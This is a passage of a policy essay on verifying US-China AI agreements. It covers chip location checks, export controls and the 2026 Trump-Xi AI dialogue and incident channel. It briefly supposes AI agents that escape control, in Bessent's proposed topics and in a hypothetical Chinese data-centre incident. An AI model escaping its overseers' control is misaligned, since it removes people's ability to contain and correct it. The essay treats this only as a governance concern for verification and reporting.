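Using location checks to deny chips to China could also make the checks unacceptable to Beijing later. Chinese officials would first know the technology as a way to keep American hardware from their companies. They already cited American proposals for tracking when they summoned Nvidia over the H20. If the United States later offered the same software as a neutral way to verify an agreement, Beijing could reasonably suspect that it had other functions.

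Nuclear safeguards are evidence that inspections can start on unequal terms and still last, since Japan accepted American inspectors before the IAEA took over. But Japan was receiving reactors and fuel, whereas China sees location checks mainly as part of an effort to withhold the best chips. Malaysia and the UAE are closer to Japan's position.

Export controls may still make an agreement easier in one respect. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating AI chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part in verification. This benefit shrinks if the controls lead China to build a large, separate chip supply. They would then have kept chips out of many smaller countries but made China, the most important participant, harder to inspect.

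The objection is strongest against software that Nvidia writes, runs and can update by itself. It is much weaker against general methods, such as drawing a random sample or placing cameras in view of each other, because Chinese engineers could examine the equipment or build it themselves. If American officials want export enforcement to prepare for an agreement, they should work more on methods that don't depend on an American company. Publishing how the checks work would also help, if the methods stay secure once they are public.

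### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two measures. Neither account mentions chip declarations, inspections or any other way for the two countries to check what each other is doing.

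Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Bessent had suggested the talks could cover AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to groups outside government.

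Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue as part of the two countries' trade talks. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports China's commerce ministry as saying they had held one session and would hold the next by the end of November. The link to trade puts the officials who bargain over tariffs and minerals in the same talks as those discussing AI, which could help if the United States wanted to exchange chips for access. That link could also make safety measures depend on unrelated disputes.

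Neither president had asked for binding limits. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi talked about keeping AI under human control.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", he said, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing a test would help each country find dangers in its own models, but it would not let the United States confirm that a Chinese developer had run the test or had released the same model it tested. To make that possible, Scher and Thiergart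 suggest running the test in a protected part of a chip that lets both sides approve the code without seeing each other's sensitive data. They doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a determined state.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced its remote-access rule. China objected to the rule but did not cancel the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and that the two sides agreed to prepare an action plan for their overall relationship. A Chinese analyst quoted in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) said Washington needed to deal with the new sources of friction it had created.

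The most specific result came a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA found no mention of this in the written statements from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compliance would be exceptionally hard to verify, because an inspector could count every chip in a military data centre without learning whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or approved it within a second.

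As of early December 2026, the published accounts of these agreements contain no provision for verification. The leaders are expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. The two countries now have a place to discuss verification, which they lacked when BIS wrote most of its controls, but they have not agreed on what to verify.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators inside a company could see how it used its chips, which location checks cannot show. But the company would have invited them, and China would have no reason to accept their findings unless it had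 a say in choosing the evaluators.

The incident channel would be a smaller place to begin. If an AI agent escaped control in a Chinese data centre, Beijing could tell Washington which site it had shut down and how many chips were involved. Washington would have to take this on trust. The two governments could agree that the country receiving such a report may ask for evidence that the chips are still there and switched off, perhaps through a live video inspection that it directs. An American company would have to provide the same evidence after an incident in Texas.
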